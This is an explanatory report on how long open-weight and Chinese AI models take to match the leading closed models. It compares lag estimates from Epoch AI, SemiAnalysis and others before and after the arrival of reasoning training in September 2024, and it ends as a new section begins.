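# How quickly open and rival AI models catch up with the leader, before and after reasoning training

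## What a catch-up lag is and how training changed in 2024

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. Since 2020 the strongest have mostly belonged to a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell access to their best models but don't release the models themselves. Other developers have reached the same level later, and many have published their models for anyone to download. The catch-up lag is the time between the leader reaching a level and another developer matching it. Analysts disagree about how long the lag is and whether it has grown or shrunk since September 2024, when OpenAI released a model trained in a new way.

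### Open-weight and closed models

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, distinguishes more levels of access. Some closed models are entirely private, some work only inside one app, and others accept requests from customers' own software through an application programming interface (API). Some developers of open models publish only the weights, while a few also publish the training data and code.

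People often call open-weight models "open source", although most releases leave out the training pipeline and the data (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Licences can also restrict use, as Meta's do. For the lag, it matters more that a release can't be undone, a point Tse and colleagues stress. A developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

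In 2023 and for most of 2024, the leading open-weight developers were chiefly Meta, which makes the Llama models, and the French company Mistral. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, statistically combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that scale, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B was the best open-weight model at the end of 2023, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took the lead in July 2024. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, four Chinese laboratories set every new open-weight record: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, in August 2025, but the larger version scored about 141, below the 145 that a Qwen model had reached eleven days earlier.

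Closed rivals also have to catch up with one another. Google, Anthropic and xAI have each spent time behind OpenAI, and OpenAI has spent time behind them. Companies can also switch between open and closed releases. Alibaba and Meta became known for open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API. Comparing Chinese with American models is therefore not quite the same as comparing open with closed ones, although the same few models often determine the results of both.

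### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to tell what a user wants. In the decade before 2024, most advances came from larger training runs.

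Post-training covers everything after that. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Using answers written by a stronger model is a shortcut called distillation. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's outputs so that it becomes more likely to produce the rewarded kind. In the version used for the first chatbots, the reward reflected which answers people preferred.

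Reinforcement learning on checkable problems uses a program instead of a person to judge a model's answers. For a competition math problem whose answer is a known whole number, the model writes out several attempts, and the program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in the successful attempts and weakens what it did in the failed ones. If the model writes code, the program can run tests on it. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can repeat the cycle as often as its computers and supply of problems allow. The method is much harder to apply to legal briefs or short stories, because no simple program can judge their quality.

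A reasoning model is one trained, usually in this way, to write out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. This lets the model break a problem into steps, detect a mistake and try another approach, but it requires more computation for each question.

### What changed on 12 September 2024

On that day OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, and the smaller o1-mini. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, the company's previous flagship, solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI didn't release the full o1 to the public until December. The September preview solved about 45% of the AIME problems and scored 73% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 51% for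 GPT-4o.

The post also reported that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and rose further when the model spent longer thinking about each problem. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining. That remark mattered as much as the exam scores to anyone trying to catch up, because a follower with too few chips for an enormous pretraining run might find this approach easier, or might find it harder for other reasons.

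The o1 model was only a partial break with earlier models. When OpenAI (2024) announced that it was "resetting the counter back to 1" with the new name, it also conceded that GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common uses. The ideas behind o1 were not entirely new either. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it as an extension of the "think step by step" prompt, which a paper had introduced in May 2022. By mid-2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on computation at the time of use, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

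The date of the acceleration also depends on how progress is measured. Epoch AI places it in April 2024 on its own index, and finds a smaller acceleration in October on the time horizons of the evaluation group METR, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures. On three of them, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI also warns that the division between reasoning models and the rest is not clean, since developers began using more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning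 and visible reasoning steps within the same few months. Models without reasoning training continued to set new records for that group until GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Still, 12 September 2024 is a workable boundary, because a lag needs a public starting date and that was the day outsiders could first use, test and try to match the first reasoning models. The pretraining era is the period before that date, and the reasoning era is the period since. Cloutier and colleagues count a further era from late 2025, when models became dependable at agentic tasks, which take many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. Here, that period is part of the reasoning era.

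### Backward-looking lag, forward-looking lag and score gap

"How far behind is the follower?" has at least three correct answers on any given day. Suppose a leader and a follower improve along smooth curves and stand at these invented scores on four dates:

| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year one | 100 | 92 |
| 1 July, year one | 110 | 100 |
| 1 January, year two | 120 | 105 |
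| 1 July, year two | 130 | 110 |

Suppose that on 1 July of year one the follower scores 100 and the leader scores 110, a gap of ten points. The leader passed 100 on 1 January, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The follower will not reach 110 until 1 July of year two, so the forward-looking lag is twelve months.

An observer on that day can measure the six-month lag and the ten-point gap, but the twelve-month lag is an uncertain forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) notes that such a forecast depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and the help that AI itself gives to developers. When the follower reaches 110 a year later, the backward-looking lag has grown to twelve months, because the leader was at 110 a year before. Most published estimates are backward-looking, so they show a slowdown among followers only after it has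 happened.

In practice, the leading score rises in jumps, and the arrival of o1 shows how a jump affects each measure. In early September 2024, the best model on Epoch AI's scale was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0, one point ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 129.0. On 12 September o1-mini entered at 136.6, widening the gap to nearly eight points. Single scores on this index are uncertain by several points, but the 90% intervals for Llama 3.1-405B and o1-mini do not overlap. The backward-looking lag stayed the same. Llama's score lay between those of GPT-4o, released in May, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, so it was about three to four months behind the frontier both before and after the launch. o1 increased the time followers would need to match the leader, which only the forward-looking lag measures. The choice between May and June arises because a follower rarely matches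 the leader's old score exactly, so the analyst has to use the nearest model above, the nearest below, or a line drawn through them all.

A change in the frontier's speed also changes the relation between the two measures an observer can take today, the follower's lag in months and its score gap. If the frontier rises at a steady *r* points a year and the follower trails it by *L* months, the score gap is *r* × *L* / 12 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by 14 points a year after September 2024. A follower four months behind would have trailed by 2 points at the old speed and by 4.7 at the new one. To hold the gap at 2 points, it would have had to cut its lag to less than two months.

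The score gap between followers and the leader can therefore widen even when the followers' lag in months does not grow. Both measures are valid. The score gap helps a buyer choose between two models this week, if the scores reflect something the buyer needs, while the lag in months shows how long a lead lasts.

### Why the length of the lag matters

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and their makers recover the money largely by charging for abilities that nobody else offers. The lag limits how long they can do so. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that models will become a commodity and the leaders' margins will collapse if open models stay capable enough at a fraction of the cost. Demand for open models is already large. By their figures, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of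 words) a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that competition among the top developers is already shifting towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness as the differences in capability shrink.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, treats the lag as time to prepare for safety risks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. While only closed models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, their developers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, and defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses. Once an open-weight model with the same ability is released, anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the release can't be undone. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's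 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen. It was then useful for hospitals and banks to know how many months they had before an open-weight model could do the same.

A closed rival therefore matters as much for pricing as an open one, since customers can switch to either. For preparation, the open-weight follower matters most. Both concerns depend on how soon followers will match what the leader can do today, but most of the evidence measures past lags. Using a past lag as a warning time assumes that followers will close the next gap about as fast as they closed the last.

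### Three views of the trend

Whether that assumption is safe depends on the trend, which analysts disagree about. Cloutier and colleagues hold that followers match each new kind of training faster than the one before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the organisation's successive estimates, gives more support to a nearly constant lag on its general index. Others find that the gap was narrowest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has widened since.

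Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Broad reviews do little to narrow this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead of closed models at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at "only several months". The estimates are based largely on the same releases, but they differ in what counts as catching up, which tests supply the scores, and whether the frontier includes models that a leader has finished but not released.

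## The view that each new kind of training is matched faster than the last

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the lag is shrinking. In their August 2026 study, open-weight models took half as long in each successive era to match the closed model that began it. Based on their scores and the models' release dates, the lag was about 17 months for the early chatbots, 8.5 months for the first reasoning models and about 5 months for the first dependable agents. If the pattern continued, open models would match the first model built with the next new kind of training about two and a half months after its release.

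### Why the tests change with the era

Cloutier and colleagues say it is a mistake to measure several years of progress by giving every model the same tests. People design a benchmark to distinguish between the models of their time. Developers then work on whatever it measures until scores approach the maximum, and the benchmark no longer shows which models are better.

This happened quickly to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), open and closed models had both effectively solved it within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024, a DeepSeek model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet both scored about 96%. Anyone measuring the lag on GSM8K at that point would have found none, even if the two models were far apart on harder work. Tests can also be too hard to compare models. Most chatbots from 2023 would score close to zero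 on a long job in a computer terminal, and luck would largely decide their order.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages benchmark scores into an Intelligence Index, keeps having to replace its tests for this reason. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the AIME math exam. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed an instruction-following test because it no longer distinguished the best models. In September the firm dropped GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test on which o1's score had drawn attention two years earlier. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which contains no test in the same form as in June.

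Cloutier and colleagues therefore split the history into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and use different models and tests for each. The drawback is that a point in one era is not worth the same as a point in another, so only the closing times, in months, can be compared across all three.

### How a lead opens and closes

The study describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory finishes promising research, trains a model with it and releases the model widely. Rivals then see what is possible, work out which advances mattered and close the gap by reproducing them in their own models, sometimes with the help of distillation. Meanwhile, the leader is working on something else. OpenAI, for example, was preparing its reasoning models while open developers were still catching up with GPT-4.

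On this view, the gap widens at the start of each era of training, so a widening gap doesn't mean that followers have permanently lost ground. Followers should also catch up faster over time, because a developer that has rebuilt its training methods once has the staff and tools to do it again. This explanation is an inference, and data on how long past gaps took to close can't confirm it alone.

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, by the model developer Lambert (2026), describes one way catching up becomes cheaper. Reinforcement learning for agents needs training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic checks. A few leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and the laboratories that follow, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects this to work well for coding, where public data is plentiful, and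 less well for law, accounting or healthcare, where data is more private. He estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months, roughly the length of an era in the SemiAnalysis study.

### The scores in each era

For the early scaling era, Cloutier and colleagues used four tests: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, the trivia set TriviaQA and HumanEval, which involves writing short programs. The reasoning tests included the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The four agentic tests cover work in a terminal, web research, banking tasks and software engineering. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves and took the remaining scores from Artificial Analysis and a public leaderboard. They ran the open models with the software, hardware and settings of their release period, so that later software improvements would not raise their scores.

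To combine the tests, they set the era's best result on each one to 100, scored every other model relative to it and took a plain average. Although the tests are weighted equally, an extra percentage point adds more to the composite score on harder tests, where the best result is lower. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are four tests and the era's best model answers 90% of one correctly and 25% of another. An extra percentage point on the first test adds 0.28 to a model's composite score, while an extra point on the second adds 1.0. In an era that is still running, a new best result changes these proportions and could move the date on which one model passed another.

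| Era | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) | Llama-3.1-405B (86) | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 (78) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (56.3) | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, other target | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (72.4) | 6 months |

The first interval runs from 1 March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo (Fortune, 2023), to July 2024. Meta's Llama-2-70B, which Cloutier and colleagues call the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9 on the composite, 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later, Llama-3.1-405B easily passed the target.

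Open models began the reasoning era much closer to the leader. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was 12.1 points behind o1. Meta's Llama-4 Maverick then disappointed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 moved the frontier further ahead. An updated R1, released on 28 May as R1-0528, closed the original gap by reaching o1's level. Newer models had already passed o1 by then, so the current leader may still be well ahead.

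The study's interval for the agentic era is the shortest of the three, at 4.8 months. It runs from 24 November 2025, the date of Claude Opus 4.5 (Epoch AI, *Claude Opus 4.5*), to 20 April 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 (SiliconANGLE, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations*, 2026).

### Whether the closing time really halves

Cloutier and colleagues call the halving "remarkably consistent", but it rests on three observations, which give only two ratios. Even if closing times had no trend, three independent values would fall in descending order one time in six.

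The catch-up times also depend on which model is chosen as the target. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the time to catch up falls from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third.

The reasoning figure is even less secure, because it depends on counting R1-0528 rather than the original R1, which came out a little over four months after o1-preview. If R1's 12-point deficit is accepted as close enough, the sequence becomes about 17, 4 and then 5 or 6 months, a large drop followed by a slight rise. The figure also depends on the starting date. R1-0528 came 8.5 months after o1-preview but less than six months after the full o1, which was released in December 2024. GLM-5.2 took about as long to pass GPT-5.2 as R1-0528 did when measured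 from the full o1.

The 17-month figure for the early era is probably too long. Llama-3.1-405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, so a smaller open model that Cloutier and colleagues did not test may well have passed it sooner. Another open model caught up much faster in the same era. DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. Cloutier and colleagues treat this as a match, and it took about seven months, less than the 8.5 they report for the reasoning era. They add that GPT-4o was easier to match because OpenAI had designed it to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than much smarter.

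The leaders also released models more often in each era. According to the study, frontier releases came an average of 213 days apart in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each closing time by the interval for its era gives about 2.4 releases, then 2.2, then 2.9 for Opus 4.5 or 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Open models needed fewer months to catch up each time, but the leaders released about as many new models in that time, or more. This doesn't cancel the gain, since later releases may have been smaller steps, but a customer who always wants the newest model has seen less change than the halving suggests.

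These objections leave a weaker claim intact. Every version of the calculation gives a longer time to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo than with the first reasoning or agentic models. Whether the agentic models were matched faster than the reasoning models depends on choices that reasonable people could make either way.

### The authors' own doubts

The open-weight Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the composite score, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit this partly to the products Anthropic has built around the model, such as its coding tool Claude Code. They say the larger reason is that benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work, especially public ones, since a developer can build training environments that closely resemble the test. They chose newer tests for the agentic era to limit memorization, but that doesn't prevent developers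 from training on similar tasks.

This weakens the agentic result more than the earlier ones. If followers have become better at preparing for well-known tests, they will catch up faster on those tests even when the gap in useful work does not shrink. The authors say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. By that standard, the latest catch-up is more substantial than R1's, however many months it took.

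They also answer the objection that longer safety testing now delays the leaders' releases, which makes followers seem to catch up faster than they do. By the dates they give, the gap between training and release was longer for GPT-4 than for Anthropic's recent models.

### A second measurement, on the Artificial Analysis index

A chart by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points in the same direction by a different method. It compares all models on one scale, version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, using scores from 17 June 2026. Of 324 open models, it keeps the 23 that beat every earlier open model. For each, it gives the backward-looking lag, counted from the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

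The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched the closed model Claude 3 Opus. It then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on the chart, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

The early part of the chart is weak for the same reason Cloutier and colleagues give for changing tests. Half of the weight in version 4.1 goes to three tests of agentic work, which the models of 2023 were never trained to do, so their scores bunch together at the bottom and their order is noisy. Solar Mini, a small model, scored above Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2-70B, which were stronger at the time, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand. The chart becomes more reliable around the peak, so it is good evidence that the gap narrowed between December 2024 and June 2026 but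 poor evidence about the pretraining era.

At least one sceptic moved towards this view. In February 2026, Lambert argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a gap of about six months was holding steady. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, *Kimi K3*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

Projecting the narrowing forward has worked less well. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that the lag would reach zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks was almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the improvement came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two.

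On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the leader. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a newer scale designed for comparing models released years apart. It uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of test questions and the ability of test takers together, so the models need not all have taken the same tests.

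On this scale, the lag when each model's weights came out was 71 days for Llama-3.1-405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag did not halve from one model to the next. For Llama, the SemiAnalysis study gives a lag of 17 months rather than 71 days. Both figures can be right, because Raschka counts from the first closed model at Llama's own level, while Cloutier and colleagues count from a much weaker model that Llama had far surpassed.

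The cycle could explain part of the pattern. Llama-3.1-405B arrived late in its era, when the frontier had barely moved beyond GPT-4, and R1 arrived early in the next era, just after a jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 64 days of a frontier that was moving much faster. That is a greater achievement than Llama's 71 days, even though the lag is only a week shorter.

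## The view that the lag has stayed nearly constant

Comparisons of single models, such as Raschka's, give erratic lags. Epoch AI averages over many months, and its two estimates are close. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by about three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average since the start of that year at four months. These figures are hard to reconcile with the repeated halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe. However, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's newsletter, described the gap as "widening slightly".

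A separate estimate by Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones and gives a longer average of seven months. The estimates use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up:

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average score gap | What counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) | No statistically significant difference |
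| Open-weight and frontier | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) | A win in at least 5% of simulated rescorings |
| The same, with a stricter rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months | 8 points (7 to 11) | A higher score |
| Chinese and American | Since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) | not given | A score within one point |

The brackets show 90% intervals, except in the last row, where they show the shortest and longest lag on any day.

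### How one scale covers models that took different tests

Like the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI likens it to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings.

The method gives each model one number, its ability *C*, and gives each benchmark two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula that connects them:

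expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The formula gives an expected score of 50% when a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast that score changes as ability rises or falls. Two benchmarks in the index, the coding test WeirdML and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level sharply, but barely separates much weaker or stronger ones, which all score close to 0% or 100%.

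The formula also works in reverse, giving an estimate of a model's ability from its score. If one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, both have an estimated ability of 150, even though they have no benchmark in common. This requires each benchmark's difficulty and slope, which Epoch AI estimates from models tested on several of the same benchmarks. If those models consistently do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first must be harder. A model from 2024 tested on both an old benchmark and a new one links the models of 2023 to those of 2026. A program fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, finding the values that best fit the observed scores. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs results on at least four to receive a score.

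The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the test results and not from the formula. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, stresses this point. Google DeepMind, which makes closed models, funded the paper and contributed researchers to it, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. An eight-point gap on the index corresponds to a larger difference in scores on some tests than on others. A model that scores 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI would be expected to trail a model eight points above it on the index by 15 percentage points on WeirdML and by 34 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling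 of the length of task that a model could complete, as METR measures it. If that still held, a leader eight points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and refits the index. In the May data, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, was 7.8 points behind the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. In the scores Epoch AI used in September, the gap between these two models was 10.7 points. The lag in months is less sensitive to such revisions because it depends mainly on the order of the models and their release dates.

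A single number for ability also hides differences between fields. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a version of the index limited to cybersecurity.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of four months is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released by then and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day in question.

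Epoch AI defines "significantly better" using a technique called the bootstrap. It draws benchmark results at random from the full collection, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the whole index to this sample. Repeating this many times shows how much the scores depend on which results happened to be available. If the open-weight model beats a past leader in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch AI counts the two as level.

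This is a low bar, because an open-weight model that loses in 94 out of 100 repetitions still counts as having caught up. If Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much depends on the rule. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60 in the May data. These are the models that had led the index in the preceding months:

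| Past leader | Score | Last day in the lead | Lag of Kimi K2.6 at release, if level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro | 150.00 for GPT-5 | 17 November 2025 | 5.1 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 10 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 4 February 2026 | 2.5 months |

Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 passes GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it was 5.1 months behind. Under the 5% rule, it may also match Gemini 3 Pro, which scored less than two points higher, and perhaps GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's table gives an interval for each model but not the results of individual repetitions, so it is unclear which row applies. Kimi K2.6 also outscored Claude Opus 4.5 (149.89), which Cloutier and colleagues chose as their target for the agentic era, but this does not change the lag on this index because Opus 4.5 never held the lead.

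The separate intervals make the models look harder to tell apart than they are. Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 150.8 to 161.4. But the upper limits for these two models and GPT-5 are all 7.6 to 7.9 points above their scores, which suggests that much of the uncertainty moves the top models' scores up or down together. Epoch AI accounts for this by comparing two models only within the same repetition.

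Even so, noisier scores make the lag appear shorter under the 5% rule, because an open-weight model will beat more past leaders in at least 5% of repetitions. Better testing could therefore lengthen the estimate towards six months without any change in the models.

A daily average of the lag also includes the wait for the next release. Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model in the data on 28 May, and by then its lag had grown by more than a month under either rule. This partly explains why lags measured on release day tend to look shorter, and why Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown by a month by 3 December.

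### Whether four months is longer than three

The one-month increase is too small to establish a trend. The calculated lag behind the October 2025 headline of three months was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and four months is well within that range. Epoch AI also changed its method. In October, it drew one line for the best models overall and another for the best open-weight models, measured the time between them at each level of ability, and averaged those gaps across levels. In May, it averaged across days instead.

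The October data were also incomplete. Epoch AI warned that the latest gap probably looked too large, because several new open-weight models did not yet have enough test results for a score. It expected OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, to improve on DeepSeek's R1-0528. In later scores, gpt-oss-120b was slightly below R1-0528, but a Qwen model from July 2025 was almost three points above R1-0528.

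The larger problem for comparing training eras is that the first estimate covers both the pretraining and reasoning eras. About 20 of its 34 months came before o1-preview and the rest after. It also averages very different episodes. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B was roughly level with the best closed model until o1-mini appeared. The average of three and a half months therefore does not mean that open-weight models were usually that far behind.

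The lag has been more even since January 2026. Using Epoch AI's September scores and the stricter rule, Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind at its release in January, Kimi K2.6 was 5.1 months behind in April, GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind in June and Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind in July. These lags show no steady trend, although seven months is too short to rule out a slow change.

### Chinese and American models

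In Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models, which uses data to December 2025, every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models were never less than four months behind. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. No Chinese model in those data had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, but Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, about nine months after o3's release.

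Epoch AI says that this gap "closely resembles" the one between open and closed models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Much of the difference between the seven-month average for Chinese models and the three or four months for open-weight models comes from the rules used to measure them. The comparison between countries uses the scores themselves and treats two models as level only if they are within one point of each other, so its seven months is better compared with the six months that the stricter rule gives for open-weight models in 2026. The two groups also contained different models in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American model, briefly brought the open-weight lag close to zero without lowering the Chinese average.

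### What a constant lag means when the frontier speeds up

During these years the frontier's rate of improvement rose from 6 points a year to 14. Epoch AI bases the first rate on ten record-setting models without reasoning training and the second on 13 reasoning models, the latest being Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In an earlier estimate using data back to December 2021, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

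The faster pace seems to have continued. Extending the trend for reasoning models to late October 2026 gives a score of about 167. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were at 166 at that time, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were tied for the lead.

The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points. The frontier takes 16 months to rise that much at 6 points a year, and about 7 months at the new rate of 14 points a year. Seven months is close to the lag under the stricter rule and well above the headline figure of four months. At the new rate, the frontier rises less than 5 points in four months, so the 5% rule in effect leaves out about 3 of the 8 points by which open-weight models trail.

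To stay a fixed number of months behind, a follower must repeat the leader's progress at the leader's speed. Suppose a follower was four months, or 2 points, behind in September 2024, and the leader then began to gain 14 points a year. If the follower had continued at 6 points a year, it would have been 18 points behind two years later, a lag of more than 15 months. The lag did not grow like that, so keeping it nearly constant was a considerable achievement for the followers. A fairly steady delay in obtaining the computing power for each level of ability could explain this pattern, but so could other causes.

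Epoch AI's scores show that open-weight models were already improving quickly before reasoning training arrived. In the year to July 2024, the best open-weight score rose by about 12 points, from 117 to 129, while the frontier rose by less than 4, so open-weight developers were closing the large gap that GPT-4 had opened. Over the next two years, up to Kimi K3, the best open-weight score rose by another 28 points, or 14 a year. That was only slightly faster than before, and the frontier was now rising at least as fast, so open-weight models stayed within a few months of the leader but did not catch up.

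The lag has been closer to constant since reasoning models appeared than it was before. In the pretraining era, it fell from more than a year to almost nothing, a change that the average doesn't show.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. First, its index relies on many public tests, and open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their public scores. Second, closed developers hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and a model without enough public results can't enter the index.

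The second problem can affect open-weight models too, but it is easier to correct because anyone can run those models and fill in the missing results. Outsiders can't test a closed model until its developer gives them access. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model, came out in April 2026 and had no score in the May data. Epoch AI later scored it at 149.2, below Kimi K2.6, so including it would not have changed which open-weight model was best.

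## The view that the gap was narrowest at DeepSeek-R1 and has widened since

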